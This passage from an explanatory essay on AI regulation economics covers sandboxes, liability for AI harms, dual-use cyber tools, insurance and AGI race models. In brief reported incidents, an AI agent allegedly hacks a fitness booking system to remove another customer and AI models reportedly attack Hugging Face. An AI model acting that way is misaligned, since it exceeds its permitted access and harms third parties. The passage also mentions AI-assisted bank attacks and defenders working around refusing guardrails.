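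Financial regulators have more experience with supervised trials. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority introduced regulatory sandboxes in 2015, which let firms try new products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 regulators have since adopted them. American and German authorities run similar programmes for self-driving vehicles.

The EU's AI Act provides for sandboxes (Article 57) and testing in real-world conditions (Article 60). Guerreiro and colleagues write that Europe's approach "closely mirrors" the one their model recommends, but the resemblance seems looser than that. In their model, the test is compulsory, and a bad result keeps the system off the market. *Operationalising AI regulatory sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) describes the sandboxes as a way to encourage innovation and help companies comply with the law, and lists attracting companies as one of the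 main challenges.

*Exploring the boundaries of AI regulatory sandboxes under the AI Act* (2026) finds it unclear how the two articles fit together and what companies must do under each, and calls on the European Commission to clarify the rules.

Acemoglu and Lensman see support for their approach in another part of the Act, which sets stricter rules for high-risk uses such as critical infrastructure and law enforcement. These rules resemble their proposal to keep AI out of the most dangerous sectors, except that their ban would end once enough time had passed without a disaster.

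The United States relies more on lawsuits and existing consumer protection law after harm occurs. Guerreiro and colleagues think this makes sense if developers understand the risks much better than regulators do and both largely agree about those risks. A developer that has to pay for the harm will then use its better knowledge.

### Whether regulators know enough

A regulator may know too little to run a two-stage scheme. To choose the 16 households in the example, it needs to know how much users value the system, how much harm to expect and how quickly a test will reveal it. Ahern also identifies regulators' capacity as a challenge for the EU's sandboxes.

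The size of the test matters less than responding correctly to its result. In the example, a test on 4 households gains 120 and a test on 25 gains 150, compared with the best possible 160. Any test on fewer than 40 households is better than none. Approving the system after a bad result, however, would lose 2,800. Regulators with limited staff should therefore put more effort into measuring and interpreting the results than into choosing the ideal number of households.

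Guerreiro and colleagues stress that the test gives the regulator and the developer information that neither had before, so the developer has no prior knowledge of the answer to hide. But they assume the results are public. In practice, the developer may run the test, collect the data and decide what to report, so a regulator would need its own access to the evidence.

Companies might also gain control of the regulator. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that dominant firms may shape the rules to serve their own interests, but leave this out of their model. If the regulator in the example approved everything from the start, society would lose 2,000, just as it would with no regulation. Large companies could also use a slow approval process to keep out smaller rivals. The model has only one developer, so it can't measure that cost.

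Gans discusses a proposal by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark for governments to license private regulators. The government would set a target outcome, such as a low accident rate, and each AI company would have to hire one of the competing regulators to ensure that it met the target. This could bring in more expertise, but Gans notes that companies might capture private regulators as well. A regulator that depends on AI companies for its fees has a reason to be lenient, so the government would still have to measure the outcomes itself.

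People who doubt that regulators can judge a system in advance may prefer liability. In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024), Gans finds that rules applied after harm, especially liability, work better than advance restrictions in many situations. But liability did badly in the example above because the developer was too optimistic, even though the example assumed the developer would always be found responsible and pay in full.

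## Liability for AI-assisted cyberattacks and other very large losses

The developer in the last example could always pay for the harm it caused, but no company could pay for the worst harm an AI system might cause. Liability changes a firm's behaviour only to the extent that the firm expects to pay. Under strict liability, a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. A commentary from LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that this gives the firm a reason to keep spending on safety until the next dollar would prevent less than a dollar of harm. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays only if it failed to take reasonable precautions. Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes the choice between the two rules as a core dispute over AI agents.

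Both rules weaken when the damages exceed what the firm owns, or when nobody can prove the cause. Misuse adds another difficulty because the person most at fault may be a criminal with no money.

### Losses larger than the firm

Suppose an AI system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a loss of $1,000 billion. The expected loss is $1 billion, so a precaution that removes the risk for $0.5 billion is worth its cost. But a company with $200 billion to lose can't pay more than that, whatever a court orders. It expects to pay a thousandth of that amount, or $0.2 billion, so it refuses the precaution. The precaution would be worth buying only if the company had at least $500 billion to lose.

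Shavell (1986) analysed this situation formally in *The Judgment Proof Problem*. A firm is judgment-proof if it can't pay in full for the harm it causes. Shavell (2005) adds that such firms do too much of the risky activity. If no precaution were available and the AI system earned the company $0.6 billion, running it would leave the company $0.4 billion better off and society $0.4 billion worse off. A company can also make itself judgment-proof on purpose by moving a risky product into a subsidiary that owns very little.

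Negligence can work better than strict liability here. Suppose a different precaution costs $0.3 billion and halves the chance of the loss, and the company has $400 billion to lose. Its expected damages without the precaution are $0.4 billion. Under strict liability, the precaution saves the company only half of that, because it still pays if the loss happens anyway. That $0.2 billion is less than the precaution costs, so the company has no financial reason to take it. Under negligence, a company that took the precaution owes nothing, so it saves the whole $0.4 billion and the precaution is worth taking. But courts have to know which precautions were reasonable. LawAI expects them to ask whether a company used well-established safety techniques, rather than whether it should have built the system at all.

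Companies that can't pay for all the harm they might cause usually take too little precaution, but *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* examines an exception. For example, a company with $100 million might face a 50 percent chance of causing $110 million of harm. A precaution that costs $35 million and cuts the chance to 20 percent prevents only $33 million of expected harm. The company still buys it, because the amount it expects to keep rises from $50 million (half of $100 million) to $52 million (80 percent of $65 million). Spending the $35 million is less of a sacrifice for the company because, without the precaution, there was a 50 percent chance that the money would go to victims. If the chance of an accident were 1 in 1,000, the company would almost certainly have kept the money, so the exception hardly matters for rare disasters. It also never arises when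 a precaution makes an accident smaller but no less likely.

### Proving the cause and dividing the blame

If victims have a 50% chance of proving that the company in the first example caused their loss, its expected damages fall from $0.2 billion to $0.1 billion. Evidence may be hard to get. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) write that many AI labs disclose too little about their safety measures and testing.

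Herbosch (2025) argues in *Liability for AI Agents* that AI fits ordinary liability law better than many scholars assume, disputing the common view that it is too unpredictable and opaque for existing law. Another commentary from LawAI favors liability over a tax on AI risk, arguing that courts can probably trace most harms to particular systems, but nobody can say how much each action by a lab adds to the overall risk.

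How well liability works depends on the harm. A bank breach happens on a known date to identifiable victims, which is not true of the harm from AI-generated misinformation during an election. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil favours making liability the centre of AI policy, yet concedes in *The limits of liability* (2024) that misinformation is unlikely to lead to a successful claim. His other example is a leading developer that publishes details of its model. If this helps rivals catch up and someone causes an accident in the resulting rush, no court would hold the leading developer liable for publishing.

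In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan proposes that if an AI system does something that closely resembles a crime or a deliberate wrong, the victim could go to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless. This might apply to an incident Axios reports, in which an Australian user asked an AI agent for a place in a full fitness class and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed another customer.

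*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* goes further and proposes that the law treat whatever an AI system does as the act of the company that deployed it. Under this rule, the law would have treated OpenAI as the hacker when its models attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

Liability can also discourage companies from studying risks, because their written findings may later be used against them in a lawsuit. Ramakrishnan considers this especially worrying because society relies on developers to discover new risks, and concludes that government rules that apply before any harm occurs are urgently needed.

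Several parties may share the blame for one accident, and contracts between them can shift the loss but don't add money to cover it. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), mock jurors shifted blame from the AI system to its user. Suppose a jury assigns 40 percent of a $1 million loss to a user who has no money. If each party pays only its own share, the victim recovers $600,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $1 million from the deployer. The study recommends this rule for negligent deployers and users of generative AI. It also finds that jurors are unlikely to blame a faultless deployer just so the victim gets paid, though mock jurors may behave differently from a jury that has met the victim.

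Criminals are the extreme case of a party that can't pay. *Papers at the Front Door* (Avis, 2026) summarises a report by the security company CrowdStrike on AI-assisted attacks on South Korean banks. CrowdStrike found the attacker's AI chat histories in folders left open on the internet, and thinks, with moderate confidence, that they may belong to a 26-year-old in China. Even if the police catch such a person, the banks are unlikely to recover much money. The loss then falls on the banks, their customers and the AI provider, and how the law divides it affects how hard each tries to prevent future attacks.

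### A head start for the defenders

AI systems that find flaws in software are dual-use, meaning they help both attackers and defenders. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a bank and an attacker that both search for unknown flaws in the bank's software. The bank repairs the flaws it finds, while the attacker needs only one to break in. Greater liability for harm from a break-in gives the bank a stronger reason to search.

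Gans finds that making the bank pay for only part of the harm can be better than making it pay for all of it, because the attacker reacts to the repairs. An attacker who expects the flaws to be repaired soon will hurry to find one first. The table illustrates this with made-up numbers, in which a breach costs the bank's customers 100.

| Share of the harm the bank pays | Bank's spending on repairs | Chance of a breach | Spending plus expected harm |
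|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 40% | 40 |
| Half | 6 | 20% | 26 |
| All, and the attacker hurries | 12 | 16% | 28 |
| All, and the attacker cannot hurry | 12 | 10% | 22 |

With full liability instead of half, the bank spends another 6 but prevents only another 4 of harm. (It still prefers to spend 12, because against a hurrying attacker, spending 6 would leave a 25 percent chance of a breach.)

The result changes if there is a defenders-only period, in which the provider gives the bank the new AI system first. The bank can then repair its software before the attacker starts, so the attacker has less chance to win by hurrying, and full liability is best, as the last row shows. Gans shows that full liability is optimal if the period is long enough, and that lengthening the period never lowers the optimal level of liability.

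However, everyone else has to wait. If the delay costs other users 2, the total in the last row rises to 24, which is still better than half liability with immediate release. If it costs them 5, the total is 27, and half liability with immediate release is better. The best policy in Gans's model may be to withhold the system, release it in stages or release it at once, depending on such costs. When AI makes both attackers and defenders better at finding flaws, staged release is best in more cases, but the defenders-only period need not be longer. Gans derives these results for a bank whose initial exposure is small, so they may not apply to a hospital running old software full of flaws.

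Anthropic's restricted release of its Mythos model, described in the previous section, gives some idea of what defenders can do with a head start. Mozilla used the model to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and fixed them. Schneier (2026) points out in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic's Mythos AI?* that attackers can therefore never use those vulnerabilities again.

But the bank in Gans's model is the only possible victim, and it gets early access. According to CSIS's *Who Pays?*, only about 50 organisations that run critical infrastructure could use Mythos in its first two months. The number later grew to about 200, mostly multinational companies. A small bank outside that group gets no time to prepare, unless a supplier with access fixes the software it uses. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) warns that restricted releases may concentrate power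 in a few companies and agencies and draw money away from repairing weak infrastructure.

### Selling the same tool to both sides

*Liability and Pricing of Dual-Use AI* (Gans, 2026) considers the liability of companies that sell the same AI service to attackers, to targets defending themselves and to people doing ordinary work. A provider that is liable for attacks has a reason to charge all three groups more.

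A higher price for AI can help even though attackers and defenders both pay it. Gans finds that when the target defends itself, a higher price reduces effort on both sides but doesn't change how often attacks succeed. Society saves the resources the two sides would have spent fighting each other. Compensating targets, by contrast, raises attackers' profits, because a target that expects to recover its losses spends less on defence.

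In a simple illustration, a successful attack earns the attacker 400 and costs the target 400. Both sides buy computing power, which costs the provider 1 per unit to supply. The attacker's chance of success equals its share of the total computing power bought.

| | Attacker's units | Target's units | Chance of success | Expected harm | Harm plus cost of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price of 1, no compensation | 100 | 100 | 50% | 200 | 400 |
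| Price of 2, no compensation | 50 | 50 | 50% | 200 | 300 |
| Price of 2, half the loss compensated | 44 | 22 | 67% | 267 | 333 |

In the bottom row, liability increases the harm by 67 but reduces the total cost from 400 to 333. Liability can therefore, in Gans's words, "improve welfare while increasing harm". With these numbers, raising the price with a tax and paying no compensation would be even better, although the victims would then bear the whole loss.

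The table leaves out ordinary users, some of whom will stop using AI if the price doubles. If they lose more than 67 in value, the liability in the bottom row does more harm than good. Gans's optimal liability balances these effects. If a single company sells the AI service, partial liability may be justified, but full liability never is as long as the service is worth providing and access to it for cybersecurity is fixed. This is probably because a monopolist already charges too much.

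Providers can also add guardrails (safeguards that block attacks). If guardrails don't hinder productive uses and competition is strong, society is best off when every provider has them. But strong competition also gives each provider an incentive to remove its guardrails when liability is too low. A rule requiring all providers to use guardrails would make liability redundant. With a monopoly and many productive users, zero liability can be best.

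Real guardrails are imprecise. Rescorla (2026) argues that providers have no practical way to stop sophisticated users from misusing a model. CEPA, a policy institute, reports that guardrails on leading Western models blocked Hugging Face's requests when it investigated the July attack, so it ran a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, on its own computers. If guardrails stop defenders more often than skilled attackers, a rule requiring guardrails could increase the number of successful attacks.

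### Charging extra for smaller accidents

A court can't collect $1 trillion after a disaster, but it can collect more than the actual damage after an ordinary accident. Chen, Hua and co-authors (*The Economic Journal*) study AI products that cause ordinary accidents and also risk extreme harm. They find that this extra liability can stop companies from giving AI too much autonomy, which can benefit society even if it reduces research and development.

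For example, suppose giving an AI product slightly more autonomy adds 10 to expected ordinary harm and 6 to expected extreme harm, but the company could pay for only a sixth of the extreme harm. The company then counts 10 + 1 = 11 of the 16 in added harm. If courts multiply damages for ordinary accidents by 1.5, it counts 15 + 1 = 16 and makes the right decision about autonomy.

The company will still choose the wrong research, because a project that reduces the expected extreme harm by 3 saves it 0.5, while one that reduces ordinary harm by 3 saves it 4.5. Chen, Hua and co-authors find that a well-designed liability rule works when research lowers all of an AI system's risks together, but can't be fully efficient when companies can direct research at the extreme risk. In that case, regulation that limits the extreme risk can do better than liability.

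Weil would have courts award punitive damages for near misses, which are accidents small enough for a company to pay for but connected to a much larger danger. These damages, added to compensation for the victim's own loss, would reflect the disaster that could have happened.

The company in the first example expects to pay $0.2 billion of the $1 billion expected loss, which leaves $0.8 billion that it doesn't expect to pay. Suppose the same flaw has a 1 in 100 chance of causing a near miss. Punitive damages of $80 billion per near miss would add $0.8 billion to the company's expected costs, so the company would buy the $0.5 billion precaution. If the chance of a near miss were 1 in 500, the punitive damages would have to be $400 billion, which the company doesn't have. Weil acknowledges that the method fails for disasters that come without warning.

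Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, raises further objections. Punitive damages for harm that never happened would be new in American law and might violate the constitutional right to due process. Near misses that are clearly related to a catastrophe may be hard to find. Courts would also have to estimate how closely the two are related, and their estimates would vary so much that companies might do better to spend money on lawyers than on safety. In the example, a jury that thought the disaster half as likely as it is would award about $40 billion instead of $80 billion, which would still be enough to make the company take the precaution.

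Weil adds that courts may struggle to collect from a foreign developer with few assets in the country where the harm occurs, and suggests treaties under which countries enforce each other's judgments. Liability also has little influence on governments that use AI, since many are immune from lawsuits and their officials care more about politics than damages.

### Compulsory insurance

Shavell's later paper examines two other remedies for the judgment-proof problem. The law could require firms in a dangerous activity to have enough assets or to buy liability insurance. A company with full insurance for the $1,000 billion loss would pay a premium of about $1 billion. If the insurer waived the premium for companies that take the $0.5 billion precaution, the company would take it. But an insurer that can't tell whether a company has taken the precaution will charge the same premium either way,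 so the company has no incentive to take it. An asset requirement avoids this problem, but could exclude a small company whose product is worth more than the harm it risks.

No private insurer would promise to pay $1 trillion. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) describes how private insurers often cover losses from nuclear accidents up to a ceiling, and the state covers losses above it. Trout proposes something similar for AI. Developers would pay the government a fee for each training run above a certain size, and the government would cover the damages from a disaster. Because developers would pay in advance, the fee could influence their decisions even about disasters that nobody could compensate.

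The fee has to reflect each developer's actual risk. American nuclear operators paid a fee based on their plant's maximum power output, which, as Trout points out, gave them no reason to run the plant more safely. Trout would instead ask experts, including the developers, to estimate the risks. A method called the Bayesian Truth Serum would reward answers that turn out to be more common than the experts predicted. If they predict that 20 percent of them will call a model very dangerous and 35 percent do, that answer earns a reward. This is meant to make honesty the best strategy for each expert who expects most of the others to be honest. Developers would still gain from understating the risk, so Trout suggests ignoring a developer's own answers when setting its fee.

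The government would use the fees to match developers' spending on safety research, which rivals can use without paying. Under the matching formula, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of the contributions. One developer that gives $4 million gets no match, but four developers that give $1 million each get a $12 million match, for a total of $16 million.

If the experts underestimate the risk, this scheme could be worse than ordinary liability. Suppose they put the risk in the first example at 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. The fee would be $0.1 billion, half the damages the company would expect to pay without the scheme.

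The actual insurance market for AI is far smaller. Tran reports that major insurers have been piloting policies for losses from chatbot hallucinations. In February 2026 ElevenLabs launched an AI voice agent that came with insurance, which Catalini and colleagues cite as an example of where they expect the market to go. They argue that companies that can monitor AI agents are best placed to insure them, because they can both estimate the risk and intervene to reduce it. These companies would charge for each use of an agent and add a premium that rises with the difficulty of checking its work.

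The cuts in coverage mentioned earlier include exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. *Three Ceilings* (Bauer, 2026) estimates how these exclusions affect companies that promise to pay if their expert advice turns out to be wrong, across six kinds of work in four jurisdictions. In 8 of the 24 combinations, the exclusions mean that a company's ability to pay, rather than the law on such promises, now limits what it can credibly promise.

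Insurers risk very large losses when many clients use the same model. If 1,000 clients each have an independent 1 percent chance each year of losing $1 million, the insurer expects about 10 claims a year and will almost never see more than 20. If they all depend on one model with a 1 percent chance of a serious flaw, the expected cost is still $10 million a year, but one year in a hundred the insurer owes $1 billion. Bauer argues that as AI improves, shared mistakes become a larger share of the remaining mistakes, because progress removes isolated mistakes faster than shared ones.

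### Benefits that nobody pays for

AI systems can also help people who never pay for them. When Mozilla fixed Firefox, everyone who uses the browser became safer. Some critics of liability therefore object that if companies must pay for harm to outsiders but aren't paid for benefits to outsiders, useful products will leave the market.

Suppose a company earns 3 from an AI service that does 4 of harm to some outsiders and 5 of good to others. Society gains 4, but under strict liability the company loses 1, so it withdraws the service. The objection is correct in this case, and society would be better off with no liability than with strict liability.

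The Foundation for American Innovation's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* (2025) lists technologies that developed under limited liability, including COVID vaccines, rocket launches, social media and most software. The list shows that American lawmakers and courts have often protected new technologies, but not that those technologies would have failed without the protection. Social media is also an awkward example to use against making companies pay for the harm they cause.

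One reply is that the government could pay for the benefit. With a subsidy of 5 and damages of 4, the company would earn 4, which is what the service is worth to society. The benefit may be hard to estimate, but so is the harm, and there is no reason to assume they cancel out. This reply is better than a common one, made in *Principles For Product Liability (With Application To AI)*, that liability isn't a ban because a company whose gains exceed the harm can pay and carry on. The common reply doesn't help in the example, because the company's gains don't include the 5 of benefit.

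Ramakrishnan prefers negligence partly because it takes more account of benefits to outsiders. Suppose the company can spend 0.5 to reduce the harm from 4 to 3. Under strict liability, it would still lose 0.5, so it would withdraw the service. Under negligence, it would take the precaution, owe nothing for the remaining harm and earn 2.5, while society would gain 4.5.

The objection is weaker for very large losses, because companies already pay too little for them under strict liability. The company with $200 billion to lose expects to pay only a fifth of the harm it risks. If its product also did $0.8 billion of good that the company wasn't paid for, the two errors would cancel out when it decided whether to offer the product. But it would still refuse the $0.5 billion precaution, which is worth buying however much good the product does.

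## Racing to build more capable AI when failure would hurt everyone

A company that can't pay for all the harm it causes has a reason to ignore part of it. The risk of a catastrophe that would kill the company's own managers and owners gives them a reason to be careful, but they would still count only their own loss. They may also face the same danger from a rival's AI if they hold back, in which case they would give up the gains from winning without becoming much safer.

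### Why a shared catastrophe may not stop the race

Suppose a company can release artificial general intelligence (AGI) at a cost of 8, with an 80 percent chance that it is safe. Success is worth 50 to the company, but if the AGI fails, the company and a second company each lose 100. The first company expects to gain 0.8 × 50 − 0.2 × 100 − 8 = 12, so it goes ahead. The second expects to lose 20, so together they expect to lose 8. A release benefits them jointly only if success is worth more than 60, but the first company will go ahead at anything above 35. The gap would be far wider if failure harmed the rest of humanity instead of just a second company.

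Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models what happens when both companies could release the system. Their expected payoffs are:

- first to release: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I
- second: SπV − (1 − π)D

Here V is the value of safe AGI, S is the second company's share of it, π is the chance that the system is safe, D is each company's loss in a catastrophe, and I is the cost of release. The term (1 − π)D appears in both lines, so it cancels when a company compares them. Being first is therefore better whenever V is above I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is.

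In the example, where the second company gets nothing, that threshold is 8/0.8 = 10. If AGI is worth 20, a company that releases it expects to lose 12, while a company that lets its rival go first expects to lose 20. The company therefore releases AGI even though it expects to end up worse off. Tan calls the range from 10 to 35 the "suicide region". If a catastrophe cost each company 1,000 instead of 100, the region would stretch from 10 to 260.

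Fear that a rival's system is unsafe can make the race worse. If the company thinks its rival's system has only a 70 percent chance of being safe, it expects to lose 30 by waiting. It would then release its own system even if AGI were worth nothing to it, because its expected loss from releasing is only 28. Tan calls this motive a "saviour premium" and cites statements by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI as examples. If two rivals each believe that they are the safer one, at least one of them is wrong.

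The cancellation depends on the rival releasing an equally dangerous system if the company waits. Suppose the rival needs another year and uses it to raise the chance that its system is safe to 90 percent. By waiting, the company would then lose 10 instead of 20, which is less than the 12 it would lose by going first. If waiting persuades the rival to wait too, neither loses anything.

Tan discusses a 2025 model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which mutual restraint is stable if the expected loss from a catastrophe exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan replies that their model describes a choice made before the race, while in Tan's model the rival is already racing. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes that racing is always the best choice, partly because one side's racing makes the other more likely to race.

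### How the number of firms affects safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model in which teams differ in ability and can finish sooner by taking fewer precautions. If the teams don't know how able they are, the chance of disaster is 1 − μ/(en), or zero if μ is at least en. Here n is the number of teams, μ measures how much ability varies, and e is "enmity", which is 1 if a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. With μ and e both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five. If two such teams know each other's abilities, the chance rises from 50 to 67 percent, because a leader with a rival close behind takes fewer precautions.

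*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide scarce resources between speed and safety. In this model, when more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of the pool into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic.

A simple race with the same ingredients, but with made-up numbers and equations, illustrates their results. Reaching AGI first is worth 100 to a firm if all goes well, and a catastrophe costs every firm 200, whoever causes it. The chance of catastrophe equals the share of its resources that the winner put into speed. If the whole industry put everything into speed, AGI would take a year on average, and if it put in a tenth, ten years. Firms discount the future at 5 percent a year. Each firm i then maximises:

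[100xᵢ(1 − pᵢ) − 200 × (sum of xⱼpⱼ over all firms)] / (0.05 + X)

Firm i puts a share pᵢ of its part of the pool into speed. That amount is xᵢ, and X is the total across all firms. In the table, firms split the pool equally.

| Number of firms | Chance of catastrophe | Average years until AGI | Value of AGI to each firm when it arrives | Chance of catastrophe if every firm's resources double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
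| 1 | 8.8% | 11.3 | 73 | 7.0% |
| 2 | 15.1% | 6.6 | 12 | 14.8% |
| 5 | 19.8% | 5.0 | −24 | 20.3% |

The value of AGI to each firm is its chance of winning a safe race times 100, minus the chance of catastrophe times 200. With five firms, that is 0.2 × 0.802 × 100 − 0.198 × 200, or about −24. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical number of firms, this value is negative and the firms race anyway. In this example, that happens with three or more firms.

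A firm that expects to lose 24 by competing is still better off than if it quit, because quitting would raise its expected loss to 40. If the other four firms carried on without it, it would have no chance of winning and would still face about a 20 percent chance of losing 200. In a UChicago Harris article (2026), Dziuda likewise explains that a catastrophe affects a firm whether or not it is in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win.

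The last column of the table shows why extra resources can make AGI safer or more dangerous. Firms choose their speed partly to beat their rivals and partly based on whether they want AGI sooner or later. Extra resources bring AGI sooner in every case, and the second motive weakens when AGI will arrive soon anyway. With one or two firms, AGI is worth having, so the firms want it early. Extra resources give them less reason to hurry, and they put a larger share into safety. With five firms, each would rather AGI came later, but extra resources weaken this reason to go slowly, so the firms put a larger share into speed.

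A government that restricts computing power may therefore make a two-firm industry less safe. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. In the example, the number of firms affects the risk much more than their budgets do. Reducing the number from five to two lowers the risk by almost 5 percentage points, while doubling the budgets changes it by half a point or less with either two or five firms.

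Even a single firm takes too much risk, because it counts only its own loss. In the example, the firm would lose 200 in a catastrophe and chooses an 8.8 percent risk. If everyone together would lose 1,000, the best choice would be a 3.4 percent risk.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that other policies can help in some circumstances. If one firm can convincingly commit to going slowly, its rivals should slow down too. A cautious public AI project could have a similar effect on private firms.

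### If there is no single winner

The advice to limit the number of firms depends on how they compete. *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025), an earlier paper by one of the same economists, reaches the opposite conclusion. In its model, every firm ends up with a working product, and the firms can share the benefits. Each firm decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make its product stronger, but the least restricted product on the market determines the risk for everyone.

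A firm that is stricter than its rivals loses business without reducing the risk, so all firms settle on the same level. When risk rises in proportion to looseness, the chance of catastrophe in the safest stable outcome is:

1 / [1 + N²(1 + v/N) / ((N − 1)αv)]

N is the number of firms, v is the value of winning relative to the loss from a catastrophe, and α measures how much a stronger product helps a firm win. With v = 0.1, the formula gives:

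| Number of firms | Strength matters moderately (α = 3) | Strength is nearly decisive (α = 30) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

In Polborn's model, the worst case is a race between two rivals. A careless firm endangers itself whether or not it wins. Extra rivals don't reduce that danger, but they make a slightly stronger product less likely to beat all the others. In the single-winner example, by contrast, a firm's carelessness does harm only if that firm wins, which happens one time in five when there are five firms.

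New firms are safer only if they aren't more reckless than the existing ones. The firm that most wants to win determines the level for all. If one of five firms values winning at 0.5 instead of 0.1, the chance of catastrophe with α = 3 rises from 4.5 to 17.9 percent. (There is also always a stable outcome in which every firm takes the maximum risk, because no firm gains by holding back alone.)

Polborn's model seems to better fit dangers that any company could cause, such as releasing a system that helps terrorists make a pathogen. The single-winner model fits better if the first company to reach AGI gains a lasting lead. According to a RAND report on early leads in AGI, rivals may imitate the leader and catch up, as they have with past technologies, or AGI may let the leader stay ahead permanently.

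Companies have less reason to hurry if their rivals do catch up. In Tan's model, giving the second company 40 percent of the prize raises the threshold for a release from 10 to 50. At 42 percent, the threshold reaches 60, where a release starts to benefit the two companies jointly. Tan therefore recommends agreements to share the winnings, and also recommends liability, although nobody could collect damages after a catastrophe that killed everyone.

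In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) study two firms, assuming that the first to release gains a larger market share but not the whole market, and that a firm can withdraw an unsafe product. Under these assumptions, competition can lead firms to release too early or too late. Firms hurry when releasing first is valuable and their systems are similar, because similar systems are more likely to both turn out safe and compete for the same customers.

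But similar systems also let each firm learn from the other's release. Suppose a firm that releases early expects to lose 5 but produces information worth 4 to each firm. Neither will go first, because it would lose more than it gained, even though the information is worth 8 to the two firms together. Choi and colleagues find that as the chance of an unsafe system rises, the typical problem changes from rushing to waiting too long. When the risk is very high, neither firm releases early, which is also best for them jointly. This result is more hopeful than Tan's, but it depends on firms being able to withdraw the product.

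### If resources are not fixed

A new AI company usually brings money from its own investors instead of taking a share of its rivals'. Suppose three firms join the two in the single-winner example, each with as much money as each existing firm. The chance of catastrophe is then 20.5 percent, slightly higher than the 19.8 percent when five firms share the original pool. The extra money has a larger effect on timing, with AGI arriving after about two years instead of five.

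A company's resources also depend on its position in the race. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public and has told investors to expect a potential market of $30 trillion. If investors give more money to the company that seems to be ahead, moving fast now brings in funding to move faster later, and a firm that slows down loses more than the models imply.

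Some safety work helps a company compete, so not all safety spending slows it down. For example, firms that build on AI models can win customers by having fewer accidents. Economic models of the AI race are about the remaining safety work, which slows a company down and which its customers won't pay for.

### How much safety is worth

The race models explain why companies spend too little on safety, but not how much society should spend. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts from the $10 million that American agencies use as the value of a life. Avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is then worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than annual output per person, about $85,000. Spread over twenty years, this is $5,000 a year, or about 6 percent of output per person. Jones gives a rounder figure of 5 percent of GDP a year.

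Removing that risk would be worth $34 trillion to 340 million Americans. A company worth $1 trillion that faced a 1 percent chance of losing everything would value removing the risk at $10 billion, plus whatever its managers would pay to save their own lives.

The $100,000 is the most that a person should pay to remove the whole risk. In practice, money may remove only some of it, so Jones models the risk that remains after spending x:

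δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

The risk with no spending is δ₀, φ is the fraction of it that money could ever remove, and α measures how well the spending works. In the main case, δ₀ is 1 percent, φ is half, and spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. The catastrophe, if it comes, happens after ten years. People should spend until the last dollar is worth as much in extra safety as it would be in consumption. If s is the share of income spent, this happens when:

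s/(1 − s) = η × δ × (value of remaining life / yearly consumption)

Here η is the percentage fall in risk from spending 1 percent more. Jones first uses cautious round numbers, with η = 0.01, a risk of 1 percent and a life worth 180 years of consumption, and gets 1.8 percent. Solving the full model gives much higher figures.

| Assumption | Best spending in Jones's paper, as a share of GDP each year |
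|---|---|
| Main case | 15.8% |
| Risk of 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| Risk of 2% | 23.2% |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% |
| Catastrophe after 20 years instead of 10 | 10.2% |
| Some value placed on future generations | 29.5% |

More effective spending on reducing the risk can raise or lower the best amount to spend, because little is worth spending when it hardly works and little is needed when it works very well. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn at random from wide ranges. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP. It was at least 1 percent in 65 percent of the simulations and zero in 33 percent, mostly where the risk was low and spending did little to reduce it.

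These figures look much too high. In the main case, spending a whole year's GDP removes a quarter of a 1 percent risk, or 0.25 percentage points. At $10 million a life, this is worth $25,000 a person, but it costs $85,000. Even the first dollars, which reduce risk more than later ones, each buy only about 41 cents' worth of safety, so on these assumptions the best amount to spend is zero.

The March 2025 paper appears to count the risk reduction from ten years of spending but the cost of only one year. Correcting this divides the benefit per dollar by ten in the main case. The 15.8 percent figure would then apply to a risk of 10 percent, and the 8.3 percent figure to a risk of 5 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Those estimates could therefore still justify very large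 spending, but justifying it at a risk of 1 percent would require more optimistic assumptions about how much the spending reduces the risk.

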